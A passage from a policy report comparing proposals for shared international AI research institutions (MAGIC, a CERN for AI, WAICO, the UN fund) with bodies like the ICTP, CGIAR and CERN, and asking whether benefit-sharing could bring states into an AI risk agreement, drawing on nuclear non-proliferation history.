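A frontier training run costs far more than the ICTP's annual budget of $35 million. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) cites a 2024 projection that training a leading model would cost $1 billion by 2027. At that price, one run would use up the ICTP's entire budget for almost 29 years.

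The projection can be roughly checked against data from Pilz and colleagues, who found that the largest company machines had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed. One of those runs in early 2025 would therefore have used roughly 20,000 of Colossus's chips. If it lasted 100 days, it would have taken 48 million chip-hours, which would have cost $113 million at $2.35 each. The computation in the largest runs has grown about 4.2 times a year. At that rate, and at the same price per unit of compute, one of the largest runs would cost roughly $970 million by autumn 2026. The close match with the projection is partly luck, since the 100 days is a guess. The estimate also leaves out the experiments developers do before the final run.

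CERN's full members' dues for 2026 are worth more than $1 billion, enough to pay for about one such training run a year. But CERN has used its main accelerator since 2008, and thousands of physicists can analyse the same collisions. Although thousands of researchers could also study one shared model, it would fall behind the frontier much sooner than an accelerator does.

### Research that needs less compute

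Most AI researchers never train a frontier model, and many can use one that someone else paid to train. The best open-weight models have usually been only months behind the best closed ones. The price of a given capability has also fallen fast, because developers have learned to get the same results from smaller models and because chips have improved. Performance per chip in the leading machines grew by a factor of 1.6 a year between 2019 and 2025.

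The cost of a task can fall even while chip rents rise. If better methods halve the computation a task needs and rents rise by 40%, the task still costs 30% less.

Running a model also takes far less computation than training it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers a model learns) for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Running the model takes about two operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. Suppose developers trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, and an evaluator then sets it 100,000 test questions of 2,000 tokens each, answers included. The evaluation involves 200 million tokens, so training took

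(6 × 15 trillion) ÷ (2 × 200 million) = 225,000

times as much computation as the test. On chips like those in Colossus, doing useful work 40% of the time, the training would take about 4.4 million chip-hours and cost $10 million at $2.35 an hour. The test would take about 20 chip-hours and cost less than $50. In practice, chips are less efficient at running models than at training them, but a university could afford the test at ten times the price.

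A fairly small institution could also afford the $10 million, if it were willing to spend nearly a third of a budget like the ICTP's on one model. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) examines whether Brazil and Mexico could train usable models well below the frontier by running older chips for longer. This would reduce their need for the newest chips, which export restrictions may keep them from buying, but older chips use more electricity per calculation.

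Interpretability research, the study of how trained models work internally, can also use open-weight models, and much of it uses small ones. In work on local languages, the scarce resources are often text, recordings and fluent speakers. This gives researchers in Malawi or Nepal an advantage that well-funded researchers in California can't easily buy.

Some evidence suggests that researchers can do good work without the largest machines. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) studied papers from leading conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with text and speech. Papers from Switzerland and Israel were less likely than average to be in the top fifth for reported chip capacity, though both countries are known for good science. But papers on evaluation and on AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, reported well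 above the median capacity. Testing an agent on tasks that take hours uses far more computation than asking it 100,000 short questions.

Being able to run a model is also very different from being able to train one. A researcher with only the trained parameters can test the model, adjust it and study its internal workings, but can't learn how different training data would have changed it. She also depends on companies continuing to release their models. A lag of a few months behind the newest models matters little for research on crop disease, but a lot for research on whether those models are dangerous.

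Second-hand chips would not help much. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median rents for November 2026 of $1.60 an hour for chips from 2020–2023, including the H100, and $1.06 for older ones. If the older chip is a V100 and the newer one does seven times as much work per hour, a calculation costs more than four times as much on the V100. A rich country's discarded chips would therefore be a less useful gift than the synchrotron parts that Germany gave to SESAME.

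### CGIAR's AI Hub and AgriLLM

CGIAR uses AI but relies on a partner to build its main AI products. The CGIAR AI Hub is in Abu Dhabi and grew out of a partnership between the United Arab Emirates and the Gates Foundation. Its most advanced product is AgriLLM, a language model meant to help farmers and their advisers. CGIAR is also developing tools to search its genebanks and plan water use, while its tools for policy and livestock are still concepts.

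CGIAR supplied much of the knowledge for AgriLLM. CGIAR's *AgriLLM* describes two workshops it held in Nairobi in June 2025, where scientists and other staff chose topics, wrote questions that a farmer, adviser or official might ask, and then agreed on answers based on evidence. The workshops produced more than 860 question-and-answer pairs, towards a target of 500 from each centre.

CGIAR and AI71, an Abu Dhabi company, use these pairs to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on specialised examples. AI71's engineers built the product, and CGIAR launched a first version in December 2025. Fine-tuning on a few thousand pairs takes little compute, so CGIAR probably depends on AI71 more for its engineers than for its chips.

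A survey of about 500 CGIAR researchers found strong interest in AI but limited use, Jones-Garcia reports in *AI won’t transform agricultural research on its own. Institutions must*. He attributes the limited use to too little training and coordination, not to resistance.

CGIAR is in much the same position with AI71 as Malawi was with ICRISAT's groundnut. It can test the product, adapt it and pass it on, but would struggle to replace it alone. The arrangement may still be sensible, because CGIAR has decades of data and field knowledge that an AI company lacks. If CGIAR keeps the rights to its questions and answers, it could also use them with another company or an open-weight model. It is too early to say whether AgriLLM helps farmers, and CGIAR has more evaluation to do.

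### AI research for a centre like the ICTP

The theory of machine learning would fit the ICTP's model best because it mostly needs mathematicians and time to think. The centre already does some of this work. Its quantitative life sciences section compares the limits of learning algorithms to phase transitions, which are abrupt changes such as water freezing, and holds a conference on the subject for young researchers every year.

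Evaluation methods, interpretability, small models and local-language work would fit too, with some rented computing. In 2025 the ICTP held a workshop in Malawi on machine learning for tiny, cheap devices. A tenth of the ICTP's budget would rent about 170 H100s for a year at $2.35 an hour. Shared among 500 researchers, that would give each about 3,000 chip-hours, or one chip for four months.

Using AI in other sciences is harder to fit into the model, because it can require a supercomputer. ICTP scientists used AI to study how atoms are arranged in the Earth's inner core, but they needed early access to Leonardo, a large machine run by the Italian computing centre CINECA. Girotto (2026), in *Applied Scientific Computing at ICTP in the Era of the AI*, says the centre's core research needs 50–100 million core-hours a year, and the amount is growing. (A core is one processing unit of an ordinary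 computer chip, and is much less powerful than an H100.) The centre's own cluster is ageing, and the ICTP plans to rely more on large European machines because constant upgrades are so expensive. The ICTP managed at first without the computer that Penney thought essential in 1963, but much of its research now depends on computers that belong to other institutions.

The ICTP has begun to arrange the same kind of access for scientists in developing countries, through a computing consortium launched in 2024. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) lists the consortium among its models for pooled public compute. African scientists were to get 10 million core-hours on European machines in 2025, and 52 proposals came in from 13 countries. If all of them succeeded, an equal share would be about 190,000 core-hours, enough to run a 100-core server for 80 days.

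The ICTP's approach does not suit training frontier models or running experiments that require changing how they are trained. The centre could afford to test the newest closed models if their developers gave it access, but the developers could withdraw that access.

Visits alone would also do less for AI than they do for physics. An associate in theoretical physics can continue her work at home with e-books and by writing to a few colleagues. An associate who has learned to test language models also needs time on AI chips once she is home, which the ICTP would have to pay for every year.

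## Proposals for a shared AI research and training institution, 2018–2026

The ICTP could add a good deal of AI to its work, but it could not train a frontier model. Most people who propose a shared AI institution want it to resemble CERN rather than the ICTP, and they differ mainly on what states should share. Some want states to build frontier models together, others want them to share compute and teachers, and a few want a joint laboratory to make AI safer. By late 2026, only the plans for compute and teaching had produced anything scientists in poorer countries could use.

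### The hub that CLAIRE never got

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, suggested a CERN for AI in The New York Times in July 2017. He thought university laboratories were too small, and companies too commercial, for problems such as getting machines to read with understanding. Companies have since built systems that can read and summarise almost any text, though Marcus disputes how much they understand. This weakens his case a little, because companies had plenty of reason to fund the work after all.

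In June 2018 Holger Hoos, Morten Irgens and Philipp Slusallek launched CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories. They wanted to link existing laboratories and build a central hub with computing on Google's scale. Hundreds of research groups joined the network, which cost them little, but no government paid for the hub. CLAIRE became roughly the kind of network without a centre that most of the governments planning the ICGEB had argued against.

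Hoos has described a future CERN for AI as a "beacon" that would "attract talent from all over the world", according to Chatham House, a British policy institute. This is attractive for Europe, but it seems likely to cause brain drain from countries such as Ghana or Nepal unless the people who leave later return.

### Building frontier models together

The most drastic proposal, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), would give one highly secure laboratory a monopoly on advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.) The laboratory's member states would forbid anyone else to train a model with more than a set amount of computation.

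They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text takes

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴

operations, so it would be six times over the limit, although the chips to train it cost only about $10 million to rent. The ban would therefore stop many universities and smaller governments as well as the leading companies.

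Any state could join MAGIC, and all members would share the benefits, beginning with scientific results such as new medicines. But very few people would work on the most advanced systems, and only after strict security checks. Even researchers from member states would see only findings that the laboratory had vetted. Hausenloy and colleagues give no cost, and they leave aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

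In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed a Frontier AI Collaborative. It might buy access to companies' models instead of building its own, and pass that access on to countries the companies serve badly, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk contracts for poor countries. A company's model may work poorly in local languages or cost too much, or the company may refuse the deeper access that local developers need to adapt it.

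Of the frontier plans, the Collaborative does the most for poorer countries, but Ho and colleagues aren't sure it would do more good than other aid. They think the obstacles go well beyond access, since a country also needs education, infrastructure and local firms that can use the models. CERN's record supports their doubts, because several countries with cooperation agreements have no physicists using the laboratory. The paper gives no budget and doesn't settle whether the countries receiving the models would also have a vote.

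The two later plans have more detail and narrower membership. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published *Building CERN for AI* in early 2025, after European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had called for a CERN for AI. The blueprint estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years, or €10–12 billion a year. The annual figure is eight or nine times what CERN's full members pay and more than 300 times the ICTP's budget.

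The institute would work on reliable general-purpose AI. Its programme directors would fund outside teams, as the American defence research agency DARPA does, and in-house staff would handle work that needs more secrecy. Members would control the institute through a board. The first members would be countries in the EU and the European Economic Area, along with trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Others might join later in a lower tier, without access to sensitive technology. The money would come from the EU, member countries and companies, and later from licences and renting out spare compute.

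The think tank wants a new institute because the EU's existing public computing centres, called "AI factories", are too small. Each can spend at most €400 million on compute, enough for about 5,000 of Nvidia's best chips at the time. At that price, a 100,000-chip cluster of the kind companies were building would cost €8 billion, about a quarter of the institute's budget.

Nobody has provided €30 billion. In November 2025 the European Commission started RAISE, a much smaller pilot with a little over €100 million in funding, which pools compute, data and grants for European scientists who use AI.

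That same month, 29 researchers and policy experts, including Hoos, proposed a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with significant AI talent, data and compute but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), they argue that without a partnership these countries must depend on American or Chinese models or fall behind. They give no total budget but project that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion by 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and that a single leading training run will cost $6.6 billion.

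Their figures also show that the partners have little compute. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of about 79,000 H100 chips, against 1,079,000 in the United States. Colossus alone had 200,000 chips seven months earlier. Such counts miss many machines, and the partnership could include countries outside the G7, but the gap is still very large. Abecassis and colleagues are counting on five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027, which would multiply the total about sevenfold. They say in an endnote that this assumes continued access to chips sold largely by American companies. The partnership's members would therefore have their own models but still depend on the United States for hardware.

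The blueprint is similarly optimistic about recruitment. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and suggests that bridge powers could "call home" many of them. But the 87 include people who left for California long ago and may not want to return, and people from countries that might not join the partnership. The partnership does hope to offer them frontier-scale machines and competitive salaries.

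Founding members would decide who gets licences to the models, perhaps in proportion to what each contributes. Other countries could take part as research partners. The blueprint names no government that has agreed to join. Malawi could not qualify as a bridge power under the blueprint's definition.

### Sharing compute and teachers

Plans to share compute and training are far cheaper, partly because they can use existing machines. Switzerland's foreign ministry and its two federal institutes of technology launched ICAIN, the International Computation and AI Network, in Davos in January 2024. Their partners include Data Science Africa, a network of African researchers, and the Finnish centre that runs the LUMI supercomputer. The Swiss supercomputer Alps, in Lugano, has more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. ICAIN offers time on such machines to joint projects on problems like food security, beginning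 with a few pilots.

An African researcher in an ICAIN project therefore gets time on a powerful computer and colleagues who know how to use it. But her government has no vote on how computing time is allocated, and the computer's owners can reassign her time when the project ends.

The ICTP's International Consortium for Scientific Computing works in much the same way. It benefits from existing staff and a long list of former students and associates, but core-hours are better suited to climate models than to large neural networks.

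The United Nations has a broader plan but has achieved less. In September 2024 the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI recommended a network of training centres that would share teachers, data and compute, and a global fund to pay for them. Governments, companies and foundations would contribute to the fund voluntarily. In New Delhi in February 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion for the fund, less than a tenth of what the Centre for Future Generations wants for Europe.

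If the fund raised the full $3 billion, spent it all on renting H100s at $2.35 an hour, and shared them equally among 100 countries over five years, each country would have about 290 chips running continuously. That would transform AI research in Malawi but would not help train a frontier model. Donors to a fund that relies on voluntary gifts may also prefer projects with their own names on them, as CGIAR's donors did.

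Guterres was in New Delhi for India's AI Impact Summit, where governments endorsed a charter on wider access to AI and an international network of institutions that use AI in science. Both are voluntary, and the summit did not create a shared machine or a budget for one. India's subsidised national programme has tens of thousands of chips, but it serves Indian researchers and companies.

China has gone furthest towards a permanent organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. By August 2026 it had 37 members, including Ethiopia, Mozambique, Togo, Pakistan and Brazil, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) from SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. Any state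 can join. A Council makes decisions and a Secretariat in Shanghai carries them out. Training and joint research come first among its priorities.

China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that, at the conference after the signing, President Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. That is 1,000 a year, or about a fifth of the number of people who visit the ICTP. If every place went to the other members, each would get about 27 a year. The value of the places depends on what counts as one, because a week in Shanghai could count the same as a doctorate. CGIAR's counts of trainees have the same problem. Because China made the promise, other members may have little say over who gets the places.

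According to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), the organisation was not yet fully operational in November 2026, and China was the first of its founding members, by then numbering 38, to approve the agreement. The Russian business site Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, though that may apply only to Russia.

The priorities that SESEC lists do not include a shared computer. At WAICO's first summit, in Beijing, an Iranian official called for affordable access to computing power and models for all countries (Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*). Sanctions could make this harder to arrange if the machines used American chips, just as they made it harder for Iran to pay its dues at SESAME.

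No G7 or EU country was among Waico's first 29 signatories (The Business Times' *Waico*). China has since invited the European Commission to join, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo.az, and China's ambassador in Washington has urged the United States to join (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). For now, China is the host and the only member with a leading AI industry. SESEC considers it an open question whether the organisation will be genuinely plural or will lead its members to adopt Chinese standards.

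### A joint safety laboratory

A safety laboratory would study how to make AI systems reliable and hard to misuse, without necessarily building the most powerful ones. Ho and colleagues call their version the AI Safety Project. It would have its own engineers and a lot of compute, and would access the best models through agreements with the companies that make them. They expect the American and British governments, leading companies and civil society groups to start it, and membership to broaden later.

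They would publish the safety findings and keep commercially valuable by-products for members, who could own them jointly or license them cheaply. This division is sensible because a method that stops models from helping to make weapons does the most good when every developer uses it, while a faster way to run a model could be a reason to join.

Chatham House adds that the laboratory could produce tests of how models behave and tools for auditing them, which companies may have too little reason to provide. It could also include researchers from countries with little compute. Much of this work is fairly cheap, and some of it needs only older models, whose parameters pose a smaller security risk.

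The difficulty is access to the newest models. Companies have promised to open their models to selected researchers, but Chatham House doubts how much this will mean without legal requirements. The laboratory might also draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see risks as they appear. Ho and colleagues suggest that some researchers could hold posts at both the laboratory and a company. This would help them stay close to the companies' work, but a researcher paid mainly by a company might hesitate to publish bad news about its model.

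No shared international AI laboratory of the kind proposed exists. Several governments, including those of Britain, the United States, Japan and Canada, have set up national AI safety institutes, and in November 2024 they formed an international network with Kenya as the only African founding member. The institutes have staff and funding, but each answers to its own government.

### Votes, places and access

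| Plan | Members or partners | What a poorer country would get | What existed in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | any state that accepts the ban | a share of the results, few research places | a proposal |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | governments, companies, charities | cheaper access, some training | a proposal |
| CERN for AI (Centre for Future Generations) | European states and close partners | possibly a lower tier, later | a proposal, and the EU's much smaller pilot |
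| Bridge-power partnership | middle powers with AI industries | possibly licences or research partnership | a proposal |
| ICAIN | Swiss government, universities, research networks | machine time for chosen projects | existing supercomputers, pilot projects |
| ICTP's computing consortium | the ICTP and computing centres | machine time | an existing staff, time on others' machines |
| UN network and fund | open to all UN members | training, data and compute | a $3 billion target |
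| WAICO | 38 signatories | membership, training | a signed agreement, a host city, China's promise of training |
| New Delhi network | institutions that volunteer | contacts with other institutions | a declaration |
| AI Safety Project | a few leading states at first | membership later, published findings | a proposal, and separate national institutes |

The expensive plans mostly serve rich or middle powers, partly because a government that contributes a billion euros will want its own researchers and companies to benefit. A partnership meant to free France or Canada from dependence on American models also has little reason to admit countries that would depend on France or Canada.

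WAICO is the clearest exception, because poorer countries have already joined it as full members, but membership may not bring them much influence. CGIAR's history suggests that funders tend to hold control, and China proposed WAICO, hosts it and has so far made the main public promise of training. Plans that offer poorer countries only access, such as ICAIN, may do more for their scientists in the short run.

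### Objections and replies

Governments considering any of these plans will ask whether it duplicates existing work. Chatham House warns that a CERN for AI could prove "too expensive, too cumbersome, or simply unnecessary". Abecassis and colleagues reply that middle powers are already duplicating work by each supporting their own companies. Training a model costs the same however many countries use it. If six countries each spent $3 billion on similar models, they would spend $18 billion in total, but they could build one together for $500 million each.

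That reply assumes they need to build a model, when they could download one. The blueprint says in one place that open models trail the best closed ones by more than six months, and in another that some trail by only three. A health ministry could easily wait three months. The case for building therefore rests mainly on the prediction that governments will stop companies from releasing powerful open models. This is plausible, but such restrictions haven't been a problem for most users so far.

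Duplication is a more serious problem among the training plans. WAICO, the UN network, ICAIN and India's network could all offer courses to the same few people in the same ministries. Malawi's computer scientists could end up dealing with several of these bodies at the same time, as its agricultural institutes once had to do with CGIAR centres. The UN's advisory body did, however, intend its network to link existing centres rather than add another.

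A second worry is that industry moves too fast for an international body. The LHC, for example, took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers a decade to build. Chatham House answers that AI chips are modular, so a laboratory can start with a few thousand and add more. The Centre for Future Generations points to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which did well with relatively little money.

Keeping up with the leading AI companies also takes money. The bridge-power blueprint projects that buying a machine as large as the leading one in each of the years 2025, 2026 and 2027 would have cost $19.5 billion in total, which seems affordable at about half of the European institute's three-year budget. The machine for 2028 would cost $20.6 billion, more than the first three combined, just as the initial funding ran out. An institute would not have to keep up if it chose different research problems from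 the companies', and both European plans lean towards this. They would then have to persuade ministers to spend tens of billions on models that may not be the best. Hausenloy and colleagues' proposal avoids the race by banning everyone else from taking part, but securing that ban politically would be much harder than solving the technical problem of keeping up.

Security is another difficulty, because each additional member gives spies another way in. Anyone who copies a model's parameters has the whole model, and expelling a member later would not recover it. The usual response is to restrict access to part of the work. MAGIC would share results widely but restrict the research, while the European institute would keep sensitive projects in-house and place newer members in a lower tier. Ho and colleagues also suggest letting researchers query a model without being able to copy it.

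These precautions are reasonable, but they most disadvantage scientists from poorer countries, who would get the results without gaining experience in producing them, as happened in some countries with CGIAR's finished crop varieties. A joint institution can reduce the conflict between secrecy and training by having those scientists work on tests, older models and local languages, where secrecy matters less.

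Finally, a laboratory might distract governments from regulation. Many harms appear only when somebody uses a system in a hospital or a court, and Chatham House fears that technical fixes to models could draw attention away from laws and public accountability. It argues that a laboratory should complement regulation, and regulators need tests that a laboratory could produce. But ministers have limited time and may prefer opening a research centre to fining a company. The EU passed its AI Act before its leaders took up the idea of a CERN for AI. Most of WAICO's members had little AI regulation of their own when they joined, and the organisation promises them training, so the objection applies more strongly to them.

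## Would such an institution bring states into a risk agreement?

Under most plans for a shared AI institution, states would receive compute, training or models without having to restrain their own AI development. The main exception is MAGIC, which any state could join by accepting its ban. The founders of a shared institution could instead admit only states that had signed a risk agreement, in the hope that the benefits would persuade governments to sign. Ho and colleagues raise this possibility but call it one of the more speculative uses of shared AI.

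### Six premises and a condition

The argument needs six things to be true:

1. The states whose restraint matters want what the institution offers.
2. The institution can keep out states that don't sign.
3. Membership is worth more than what those states could get elsewhere.
4. The institution doesn't spread the danger that the agreement limits.
5. Its funding lasts as long as the restraint.
6. Somebody will suspend a member that breaks the agreement.

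Much of this fits into one condition. Let *b* be what the institution is worth to a state, *e* the share of that value outsiders get anyway, *q* the chance that the funding lasts, and *c* what restraint costs the state, after counting its gains from the restraint of others. Joining pays if

*q*(1 − *e*)*b* > *c*.

This is the inequality set out earlier, with an allowance for the money running out. To see how it works, take *b* = 100, *e* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.7. These numbers are only illustrative, and so are the later variations on them. The left side is

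0.7 × 0.2 × 100 = 14,

so an institution worth 100 would persuade a state to accept restraint only if it cost less than 14.

Doubling the institution's value would raise the 14 to 28, and so would cutting the outsiders' share from 0.8 to 0.6. Making the funding certain would raise it only to 20. A founder who wants signatures should therefore consider limiting what outsiders can get before paying for a bigger laboratory. A members-only cash grant of 20 with the same chance of lasting would persuade as many governments as the institution worth 100, because outsiders would get none of it.

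The condition assumes that restraint is hard to undo. If a state can resume its AI development as soon as the money stops, it bears the cost only while it receives the benefit, so *q* drops out of the condition and the state would accept any cost below 20. It would be easier to recruit, but its restraint would last only as long as the funding.

A state may also sign and then cheat. Suppose the benefit of membership is worth 14, and there is an even chance that the other members catch a cheating state and suspend it before it receives that benefit. A state that loses 10 through restraint will sign, because 10 is less than 14. But it gains only 4 by complying, compared with an expected 7 by cheating, so it will cheat. Only states that lose less than 7 through restraint would sign and comply.

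The condition leaves out the danger an institution might spread. A government deciding whether to join may not care about that danger, so the sponsors have to.

### What the nuclear bargain offered

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best-known attempt at such a bargain. It recognises the parties' "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits them to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article X of the biological weapons convention later repeated the phrase "fullest possible exchange". The IAEA provides much of the help through its technical cooperation programme, which sends experts, trains staff and supplies equipment for uses such as treating cancer and controlling insects.

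Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and most have kept their promise not to build nuclear weapons. But they had reasons to join besides Article IV, which promises cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology. States are more willing to forgo nuclear weapons if their neighbours do too, and many governments had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them or a superpower pressing them to sign. So nobody can say how many states joined because of Article IV.

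The bargain also did little to keep its benefits from states outside the treaty. The IAEA gives technical cooperation to its members, including India, Pakistan and Israel, none of which has joined the treaty. In 2008 the main nuclear exporters agreed to let India buy civilian technology while keeping its weapons. The value of *e* was therefore high for some of the states that most needed a reason to sign.

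There is some evidence that politics affects how much aid countries get. Countries that disagree with the United States tend to get more technical cooperation while they sit on the IAEA's board, or after they make significant concessions on nuclear policy. This is consistent with donors rewarding concessions, but the countries might have made those concessions anyway. Some governments also don't value the aid much. The Stimson Center's *The Role of the IAEA in Balancing Security and Development Priorities* reports that several in the global South have distanced themselves from the agency because they don't see how it is useful to them.

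A state may comply less with an agreement once the promised benefit is withdrawn, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The deal took effect in 2016, but the United States left it in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Wasil and colleagues note that Iran kept complying for a while, according to the IAEA, and then reduced its compliance as the sanctions tightened. Sanctions relief and scientific training are different benefits, but both depend on another country's government. A state offered ten years of compute would have to consider whether later leaders in Washington or Beijing might withdraw it.

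### Whether peaceful help spread nuclear weapons

Such a bargain defeats its own purpose if the benefit helps states build what they have promised not to build. Political scientists have argued about this for years.

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of states signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that states with more of these agreements were more likely to start a nuclear weapons programme and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. Civilian nuclear help trains people and lowers the expected cost of a weapons programme, so a state that has received it may start a programme in response to a threat that would not otherwise have justified one.

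In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied the IAEA's technical cooperation, the most widely available source of nuclear help. They found that states receiving aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and handling spent fuel, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons.

These are correlations, and a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for help. Suppose 10 states in 100 secretly want weapons, and 8 of them request and receive fuel-cycle aid, along with 12 of the other 90. Then 40% of the recipients will seek weapons, compared with 2.5% of the rest, even if the aid has no effect. Researchers can control for threats and other visible motives, but secret intentions are hard to measure.

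In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) compared states that generated nuclear electricity, or were building reactors to do so, with states that did neither. States with energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons or, if they sought them, to acquire them.

Miller accepts that a nuclear energy programme teaches skills useful for building weapons and gives a government political cover, because it can cite Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty when it buys sensitive technology. But he argues that two political effects make proliferation less likely. An energy programme attracts attention, because the state buys from foreign firms, intelligence agencies can watch its reactors and scientists, and inspections are usually required. It also gives the state more to lose from sanctions.

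Hymans (2011) argues that civilian nuclear cooperation may often "subtly but seriously hamper" weapons capacity in developing countries. His main case is Yugoslavia. This could happen through brain drain, for example, if the scientists who would have built the bomb take their new skills abroad.

The studies measured different things, so most of their results could be right. A power station bought from abroad under inspection may add little risk, while help with enrichment adds a good deal. Miller's result is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because only about ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, and with so few cases a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

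For AI, helping a government train large models is closer to fuel-cycle aid, while providing a tool that diagnoses cassava disease is closer to supporting a cancer clinic. Miller's point about attention applies best to shared computing, because data centre staff can monitor how members use it. Nobody can monitor a state's use of a downloaded open-weight model in the same way.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate? (2025)* examines the dangers of joint safety research, which might advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. It identifies verification methods and shared protocols as areas that may be suitable for cooperation between rivals. A risk agreement would also need these methods and protocols.

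### Who would suspend a violator

The nuclear bargain relies on one agency, the IAEA, both to provide help and to look for cheating. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, writes that nobody has settled which of the agency's aims should come first, and that the conflict among them sometimes slows its adoption of better inspection tools. Roberts also finds no consensus on how to treat countries that may have broken the rules. An official who runs projects in a country needs that government's goodwill, which is a reason to keep the staff who provide benefits separate from those who inspect.

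The IAEA has withdrawn benefits at least once. In 2007, after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran, the IAEA's board cut off nearly half of the agency's technical projects there. Iran kept enriching uranium. The projects were worth much less to Iran than its enrichment programme, so even a prompt and certain suspension would not have changed its decision.

The chemical weapons treaty has a similar record. In 2021, about eight years after Syria joined, the treaty's members suspended some of its rights, including its vote, for using chemical weapons and obstructing inspectors. CERN was also slow to end its cooperation with Russia, even though Russia was not a member.

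Shared compute makes suspension easier to enforce because the operator of a data centre can cut off a user in minutes, but getting governments to give the order is difficult. Under most treaties, an accused state's allies can hold off a penalty by delaying the vote on it. Founders could avoid this by making suspension automatic once inspectors report a serious breach and requiring a vote to lift it.

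### AI benefits and a conditional treaty

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) examines whether access to AI could persuade states to accept safety rules. It considers sharing resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and money from AI profits or taxes. Dennis and colleagues think conditional access could change the incentives of states that would otherwise ignore common standards, but they list five difficulties, which match the premises fairly closely.

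The market might supply the benefits without such an institution. By January 2025, people in most countries could use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and most of the world could download models close to the frontier. Price is still a barrier for some. About a million words in and out of a leading model cost about $18, which was 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. But the price has been falling quickly, so an institution that offered cheap access would be worth less each year to a state deciding whether to sign.

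Sponsors might also refuse to pay. Only five of 31 rich donor countries met the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023, so Dennis and colleagues expect recipients to be sceptical of promises. A government may hesitate to give valuable technology to a state that might become a competitor, or to a rival's friends.

Sharing could also increase the danger. More people could misuse the systems, and a state too far behind to compete might catch up enough to enter the race. Dennis and colleagues suggest offering access over the internet, where a provider can limit what users do, and checking that nobody uses shared compute to train a risky model.

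Their last concern is coercion. A powerful state could introduce a new restriction on AI exports and then offer to lift it for countries that signed. Or it could let a country come to depend on its models and then threaten to withdraw them. This is a problem for the bargain, because dependence is what makes suspension effective. A sensible government would foresee this and might decline to join.

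*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that such benefits might support. It would regulate models trained with more than a threshold amount of computation, whether companies or armed forces built them. Public AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold and test the models during development. Development could continue unless the institutes found an unacceptable risk, in which case the government concerned would have to make sure that work on the model paused.

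Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computation each customer used. Governments could track chips using customs and financial records, satellite images and inspections.

Scholefield and colleagues say the treaty would need both the United States and China. They wouldn't exempt an international research institute from the rules, which helps stop a shared laboratory from becoming a source of the danger. Other drafts would make an exception. Scholefield and colleagues describe one by Tolga Bilge that would allow training above 10²³ operations only in a joint laboratory, and forbid it altogether above 2.5 × 10²⁵. Outsiders would then have few alternatives to the laboratory, because nobody else could legally build a comparable new model. But governments would have to accept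 the ban before the laboratory could offer them this advantage.

Scholefield and colleagues think sharing benefits and controlling trade are more promising incentives than joint research. They review an earlier proposal under which certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would lower *e*, the outsiders' share, in the participation condition. If the share fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the institution worth 100 would justify restraint costing up to 42 instead of 14. The trade restrictions would also be the kind of pressure that Dennis and colleagues worry about.

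### How the five institutions compare

None of the five science institutions was designed to support a risk agreement, so the table shows only whether each has the features it would need to do so.

| | ICTP | CGIAR | ICGEB | SESAME | CERN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do powerful states want it? | little enthusiasm at the founding | they fund it, but need it less | several stayed out | some rivals in the region do | yes, even non-members |
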